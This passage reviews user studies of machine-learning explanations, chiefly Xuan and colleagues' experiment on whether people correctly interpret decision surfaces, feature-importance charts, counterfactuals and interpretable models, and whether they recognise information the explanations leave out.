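People also did better in other tests of understanding when they were shown how a model works. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with machine-learning experience read the displays of an additive model more accurately than SHAP displays of a black box. *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment on university admissions in which people learned more about an algorithm when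 they could see its workings. They did not feel that they understood it better, so a survey of opinions alone would have missed the benefit.

### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

Xuan and colleagues tested only interpretable models, not black boxes, so that every explanation would be faithful and any misunderstanding would come from the reader (a later version of their paper is titled *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*). The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half of the 200 British participants saw a logistic regression that used all seven, and the rest saw a decision tree that used three. Nearly four fifths of the participants said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

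Everyone saw four explanations, each for a different patient and disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction for one patient changes with two of the features
- a counterfactual, such as a statement that the model would have put the patient at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as a formula with a table of coefficients

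For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Recognised missing information |
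|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

People understood the model no better than any of the explanations derived from it. Participants who saw the model's diagram answered half of the true-or-false questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Participants also rated the model the hardest to understand, more than two points below the decision surface on a seven-point scale. The two kinds of model tested are the ones textbooks most often give as examples of interpretability, and both models were small.

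The comparison is somewhat uneven because participants checked different statements for each explanation. They could check a statement about the decision surface by finding a point on a map, but for the tree they had to trace a new path after changing a measurement. Some of the gap between 85% and 50% may be due to differences in how hard the statements were to check.

The low scores for missing information show that people readily went beyond what they had been told. For example, the importance chart shows how much each feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Most participants were still willing to judge a statement that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase that risk. Many people believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so participants may have answered from general knowledge. With the decision surface and the counterfactual, people tended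 to assume that the two features shown were the most important, although the researchers had picked the features for the decision surface at random. With the tree, they tended to treat the root as the most important feature, the same mistake that Bell and colleagues had found.

When readers have the model itself, the answer "cannot infer" is open to dispute. One statement claimed that blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's result. If "impact" means the total improvement from all the tests of a feature, readers would need the training data to judge the claim, so the intended answer, "cannot infer", is correct. But a careful reader might instead have changed each measurement in turn, seen which ones altered the result, and reached a sensible conclusion. A complete model has no hidden parts, so what readers cannot infer from it depends on how the question is defined.

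Xuan and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. People were significantly better at recognising missing information with the counterfactual than with the other three explanations. But they were not significantly better at this with the model itself, which they understood least, than with the two clearest displays. With only four explanations, the pattern depends heavily on the counterfactual. The data do show that a clear display gives little protection against wrong conclusions, since people who answered more questions about stated information correctly were not reliably better at noticing what was missing.

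Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. For stated information, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. But when information was missing, people shown the importance chart or the model itself were more confident if they wrongly thought they could judge the statement than if they saw that they couldn't. Readers therefore can't rely on feeling sure that they understand an explanation, and organisations can't rely on asking people whether they found it clear.

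### Several displays of one model

Xuan and colleagues propose, as one remedy, combining explanations so that each supplies what another lacks. For instance, an importance chart next to a map of the decision surface would show readers whether the two features on the map are the most important ones. This is easier to do well with an interpretable model, because a program can calculate every display exactly from the same formula or tree. Two post-hoc explanations of a black box may disagree, and the reader can't tell which to believe.

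Xuan and colleagues did not test combinations of displays, and Bell and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about them. Bell and colleagues gave participants both a ranking and a tree diagram, and many still followed the diagram when the ranking contained the answer. Showing one display for each question may work better, such as the points for a different loan when an applicant asks about borrowing more. *Rules or Weights?* notes that earlier studies disagree on whether linear models or rules help people more, and compares weights, rules and a hybrid of the two. Its participants had to predict a model's output and also work out what change would alter it, so the study can distinguish people who can only predict the output from those who also know how to change it.
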